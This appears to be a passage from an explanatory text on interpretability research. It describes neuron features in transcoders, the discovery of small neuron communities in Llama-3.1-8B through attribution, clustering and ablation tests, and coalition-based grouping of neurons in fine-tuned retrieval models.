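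Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has an input direction that determines when it fires and an output direction that it adds to the residual stream. A gated neuron has two input vectors, but when it fires strongly, it responds mainly to their sum or their difference, depending on the sign of its activation. The researchers therefore compared every feature with both poles of every neuron. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

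In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features accounted for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Neuron features make up only 6% to 37% of the dictionary in the same layers, but they fire more than ten times as often as other features. They are rare in early layers.

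Neuron features were also more stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, about 94% of the neuron features reappeared, compared with 9% of the others. They conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original layer. This is a little too strong for very large dictionaries. In their own results with a million features, about half of the features that reappeared were not neuron features, though these were still a tiny fraction of the dictionary.

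Neurons and transcoders have different strengths as replacements for the layer. The researchers first kept only the strongest neuron activations at each position, without further training. This reproduced both the layer's output and the model's predictions less accurately than a transcoder did. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the neurons did better than the transcoder on the predictions (measured by KL divergence) but still worse on the layer's output. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. In circuits, however, neurons left more of the computation unexplained than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did, so the tie on verb agreement may not hold for every task.

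Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the features and almost none of the neurons. This agrees with the finding that the "social security" neurons in Pythia detected the phrase as a group, but each fired on other phrases. In a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model, which has far more neurons, the share of phrases with a matching neuron rose to 20%.

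## Six neurons that choose the word after “an”

Arora and colleagues chose verb agreement and state capitals before they looked for the neurons involved. This approach can only find neuron groups for tasks that someone has already thought of. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), from Goodfire and Imperial College London, started with the neurons instead. They recorded which neurons mattered for millions of predictions by Llama-3.1-8B, looked for neurons that often mattered for the same predictions, and only then asked what each group does. They call these groups communities.

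### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

Half of the ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. Existing knowledge partly guided the search, because the researchers added nearly half a million prompts, such as computer code and quiz questions, to cover behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

For each prompt, they scored every neuron by

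$$\text{score} = \left|\, a \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial a} \,\right|$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation at the last token and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. This is an ordinary attribution score without its sign, so a neuron that works against the top prediction can score as high as one that supports it. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where attribution seemed to be spread over more neurons.

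They tested the score on the 28 neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had already linked to addition. On plain sums, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores in that layer included 17 of the 28. Forty random neurons would include fewer than 0.1 of them on average. The score also recovered 20 of 26 neurons for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. So it finds many of the right neurons with little computation, but the search is stricter than this test because it keeps only five neurons per layer for each prompt.

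The researchers next linked neurons that were often in the top five on the same prompts. A raw count would favour neurons that are important almost everywhere, so they used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a count lies above the count expected by chance. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would coincide on about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they coincide on 40, the z-score is about 9.5. Two neurons that are each in the top five on a million prompts would coincide on about 100,000 by chance, and an excess of 30 would be well within chance variation. The researchers kept a link only if the neurons coincided at least five times and the z-score was at least 8.

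An algorithm called Leiden then divided this graph into groups by looking for the division that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{groups}} \big(\text{total weight of the links inside} - \gamma \cdot \text{number of pairs inside}\big)$$

The weight of a link is its z-score, and $\gamma$ sets the resolution. Suppose there are two pairs of neurons, with a link of 300 inside each pair and a link of 50 from each neuron in one pair to each neuron in the other. Merging the pairs into one group adds the four links of 50, a gain of 200, but subtracts $\gamma$ for each of the four new pairings, a total of $4\gamma$. The algorithm therefore merges the pairs if $\gamma$ is 32 and keeps them separate if it is 64.

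No single resolution $\gamma$ suits every behaviour, so the researchers ran the algorithm at 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

### Three tests for a group

Neurons that are often important together may still do unrelated things. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested each group by ablation on about nine million new prompts. For a chosen set of layers, they set different neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction:

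| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

If the intact model gave a token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the probability had fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean it had fallen to about 82%.

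The XOR network shows why the third test is useful. On the input (1,1), the correct answer is 0. Removing $h_2$ makes the network answer 1, so $h_2$ is necessary. Keeping only $h_2$ gives the correct answer, so it also looks sufficient. But the network also answers 0 with both neurons removed, because $h_2$ is needed only to cancel $h_1$. Layer necessity excludes cases like this, where the prediction doesn't depend on the chosen layers.

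A group could pass the test on all of its layers or only on some. The researchers tried every unbroken stretch of the group's list of layers, which gives 21 stretches for a group in six layers. "Sufficient" therefore means only that the group can replace its own layers' MLP neurons while attention and all the other layers work normally.

### Essential or crucial

After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama predicts "essential" with 75% probability. When the researchers zeroed six neurons, the top prediction became "crucial", at 33%, which fits the meaning of the sentence but can't grammatically follow "an".

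The six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, one in each. They belong to a group that passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". The group is therefore very specific, but this doesn't show how often the model uses it after "an". To find out, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and intervened in the six layers:

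| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| all except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| all except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token had an average probability of 0.57 in the intact model, so a change of 0.42 is large. Removing six random neurons made almost no difference to most predictions. Removing the actual group also had little effect on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model can still complete with "example".

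The last row is the most impressive result. Zeroing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers barely changes the prediction, even though it gives the later layers very unusual input. The four always-on neurons can't explain this, since keeping only those four gives a divergence of 3.15.

Oddly, removing the six neurons does more harm than removing nearly everything. This may be because other neurons in these layers support words that suit the meaning, including "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them, but Shilov and colleagues did not test this. The six don't pick "essential" by themselves. The other 26 layers are intact and can supply words that suit the sentence, and the six favour those that begin with a vowel.

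### All 64 combinations

The researchers also tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. They kept every other neuron in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones, so no other neuron there could make up for a missing member.

| Members of the group left active | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
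| all except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| all except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest and removes most of the damage by itself, but the group works almost perfectly without it.

The interaction formula for pairs confirms that these neurons are redundant. With negative KL divergence as the score, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 have an interaction of about −0.58. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can together replace the strongest neuron without the other three, and they do at least as well as some pairs that include it.

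Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting", which means that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. A made-up example shows how it could work. Suppose the rest of the model puts "crucial" 2 logits ahead of "essential", and six neurons raise "essential" by 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. If these are the only two candidates, the results are:

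| Active neurons | Lead of "essential" in logits | Probability of "essential" |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 13 | over 99.99% |
| all except the strongest | 8 | 99.97% |
| all except the two strongest | 4 | 98% |
| all except the three strongest | 1 | 73% |
| only the strongest | 3 | 95% |
| none | −2 | 12% |

In this example, each neuron adds the same amount whether or not the others are removed, and the group looks redundant because the full lead is much larger than necessary. The real neurons may work like this, or some may fire more strongly when others are missing. KL divergence can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing the remaining neurons' activations before and after each removal could.

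The search found this group even though gradient estimates can miss neurons that back each other up. In the example, the gradient is tiny when the model is almost certain of "essential", but it is equally tiny for all six neurons. The search only compares neurons within the same layer, so a reduction that affects all of them equally doesn't change their ranking.

Other groups are less robust. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta", but without the group it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the group's average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six neurons can't compensate for its loss. If the intact model were certain of the name, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the name's probability fell to less than 0.1%. The group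 may work with induction heads, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Groups for grammar, phrases and sums

The search found thousands of groups. Many have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, while others extend over about 15 layers. These examples show how removing a group changes the model's top prediction:

| What the group does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Intact model | Without the group |
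|---|---|---|---|---|
| chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | "are", 100% | "is", 65% |
| detects the plural "-s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | "are", 13% | "leaders", 53% |
| chooses the ending of an ordinal | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | "nd", 100% | "th", 99% |
| multiplies and divides | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | "47", 100% | "43", 51% |
| promotes "each other" | 6 | "come together to help" | "each", 81% | "their", 67% |
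| holds back "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions", 21% | "fractions", 74% |

The plural group seems to mark the noun as plural for the rest of the model. Without it, the model continues as if the text had said "some NGO", which makes "leaders" a sensible next word. The phrase group promotes "each" only where "each other" is likely to follow, so it is more specific than a list of promoted tokens would suggest.

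A separate group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 handles addition, including sums in ordinary sentences, such as one that splits 43 cases into 40 at the border and three elsewhere. The multiplication group also helps convert kilometres to miles.

To classify the groups, the researchers gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 prompts for each group with the predictions before and after ablation. It sorted 5,281 groups found at $\gamma = 256$ into eight classes:

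| What the groups do | Share of the explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| complete familiar phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| hold back particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| handle formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| promote the vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| finish words that are split into several tokens | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| look up or compute an answer | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| choose grammatical forms | 15.3% | 2.9% |
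| anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

There are few grammar groups, but each applies to many prompts, since almost every text needs articles and agreement. There are more topic groups, such as those for football or abstract algebra, but each is useful on few prompts. The classes also differ in depth. Neurons that suppress or promote particular tokens are mostly in the last layers, as in GPT-2, while neurons for retrieval and computation are most common around layers 17 to 22, where Llama's addition neurons are.

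These shares are only a rough guide. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and that people would have to inspect many of the groups by hand to find where a behaviour begins and ends.

### One prompt in ten

The ablation results don't depend on the labels. For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. Requiring a single group to pass on more layers at once, or allowing fewer neurons per group, lowers this share:

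| Largest group allowed | Layers explained together | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

Even in the third row, the group doesn't explain the model's 20 other layers. "Explained" therefore means that a small group accounts for what some of the MLP layers contribute to a prediction.

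Pooling six resolutions nearly doubled the coverage of the best single resolution, which was 5.7%. Adding eight more would have raised coverage only to 10.4%, so the choice of resolutions is not what limits it.

Some of the coverage may not depend on which neurons are grouped together. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, so every group kept its size and layers. The shuffled groups still passed the tests on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some neurons may be powerful enough for a group to pass regardless of its other members. Thousands of groups, each tested on many stretches of layers, also have many chances to pass by luck. The real groups did better, but passing on a few prompts is weak evidence that a group's neurons work as a unit.

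The same run shows how much the gradient matters. Ranking neurons only by the size of their activations reduced coverage to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. Ranking by the gradient alone gave 6.3%. Recording which neurons fire strongly together would therefore have been a poor way to find these groups.

### Behaviours the search can miss

The 10.3% may underestimate how much of the model works through small groups, because the search looks only at the last token of each prompt and many tasks use neurons at several positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others add them at the end, and the search can't connect the two. The verb-agreement circuits had important neurons at both the subject and the word before the verb, but this method would find only the latter.

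At each resolution, the algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group. If a neuron helps with both dates and prices, the algorithm has to put it in either the date group or the price group, or merge the two. Pooling the resolutions allows some overlap between groups but doesn't remove the restriction.

The search also tends to miss rare behaviours. Two neurons are linked only if they coincide on at least five prompts, so a behaviour that occurs less than once in two million prompts will usually leave no link. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training reserves small groups for frequent tasks that need exact answers, such as closing a parenthesis, because this reduces interference from other tasks. The groups they found fit this idea, but because the search finds frequent behaviours more easily, it would find similar groups even if the idea were wrong.

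### Coalitions of neurons that interact

Chowdhury and colleagues had already grouped neurons differently, by how their effects combine. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on search tasks, such as scoring how relevant a document is to a query. The fine-tuning changed only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14. They ablated a neuron by restoring its weights from before fine-tuning, which removes what it learned for the new task and leaves the rest.

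The method borrows from game theory the "hedonic game", in which players care only about who else is in their group. Here the players are the neurons of one layer, and a number for each pair takes the place of a preference. One way to calculate this number is

$$\phi_{ij} = \big(1 - |\cos(v_i, v_j)|\big)\,\rho_{ij}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the neurons' output vectors and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their activations. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.8 score 0.72 if their output vectors have a cosine of 0.1, but only 0.08 if the cosine is 0.9. The formula therefore favours neurons that fire together but write different things to the residual stream.

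The alternative is the interaction $\psi$ from the first section. The 2025 preprint put a minus sign in front of it. The version published in 2026 drops that sign, so complementary pairs now get high values. But the two versions report identical results, so at least one of the formulas can't have produced them.

To form groups, the algorithm samples many sets of 2 to 10 neurons and finds, for each neuron, the sampled set with the best partners. It then draws arrows from the neuron to its three best partners in that set. A group is complete when arrows connect all its members and no arrow leads outside the group. For example, if each neuron had only one arrow, A and B would form a group if they pointed to each other. If C pointed to A, it could join a group only after the algorithm had removed A and B and drawn new arrows.

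The resulting groups did much better than groups from standard clustering, which puts neurons with similar activations together. These are the results for Llama on the relevance task:

| How the researchers formed the groups | Drop in ranking score after removing a group | Match with a known search statistic ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| k-means clustering | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| hierarchical clustering | 0.04 | 0.17 |
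| output vectors and correlation | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| interaction | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The last column shows which quantity long used by search engines, such as how rare the query's words are, best matches a group's average activation. The groups' activations also predicted relevance on new data better than those of groups formed by clustering, with an average $R^2$ of 0.47 compared with 0.21. Chowdhury and colleagues also report stronger interactions inside their groups, but this is partly because the method selects for strong interactions.

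The drop of 0.14 is surprisingly large. The extra training had raised Llama's ranking score from 0.18 to 0.75, so one group would account for about a quarter of the gain. Eight layers took part, and a typical layer has about 500 groups with more than one neuron, so most groups can't each contribute that much separately. The figure may describe unusually important groups, or many groups may depend on one another.

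A typical layer has one group of more than 150 neurons and about 100 pairs. When the researchers matched groups in neighbouring layers, about 60–75% usually vanished from one layer to the next and most of the others split, while groups almost never merged. They suggest that the later MLP layers mainly filter and refine features. But they call this analysis exploratory, because it compares only neighbouring layers, and the residual stream carries a group's output to all later ones. A group whose output is first used three layers later would therefore count as vanished.

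This method could not have found the "an" group, which has only one neuron in each of its layers. Even a version extended to compare neurons across layers would probably separate its neurons, because the method looks for positive interactions, and the neurons in layers 5 and 14 interact negatively. Shilov and colleagues' search can put redundant neurons in the same group because it tests only whether they are important on the same prompts.
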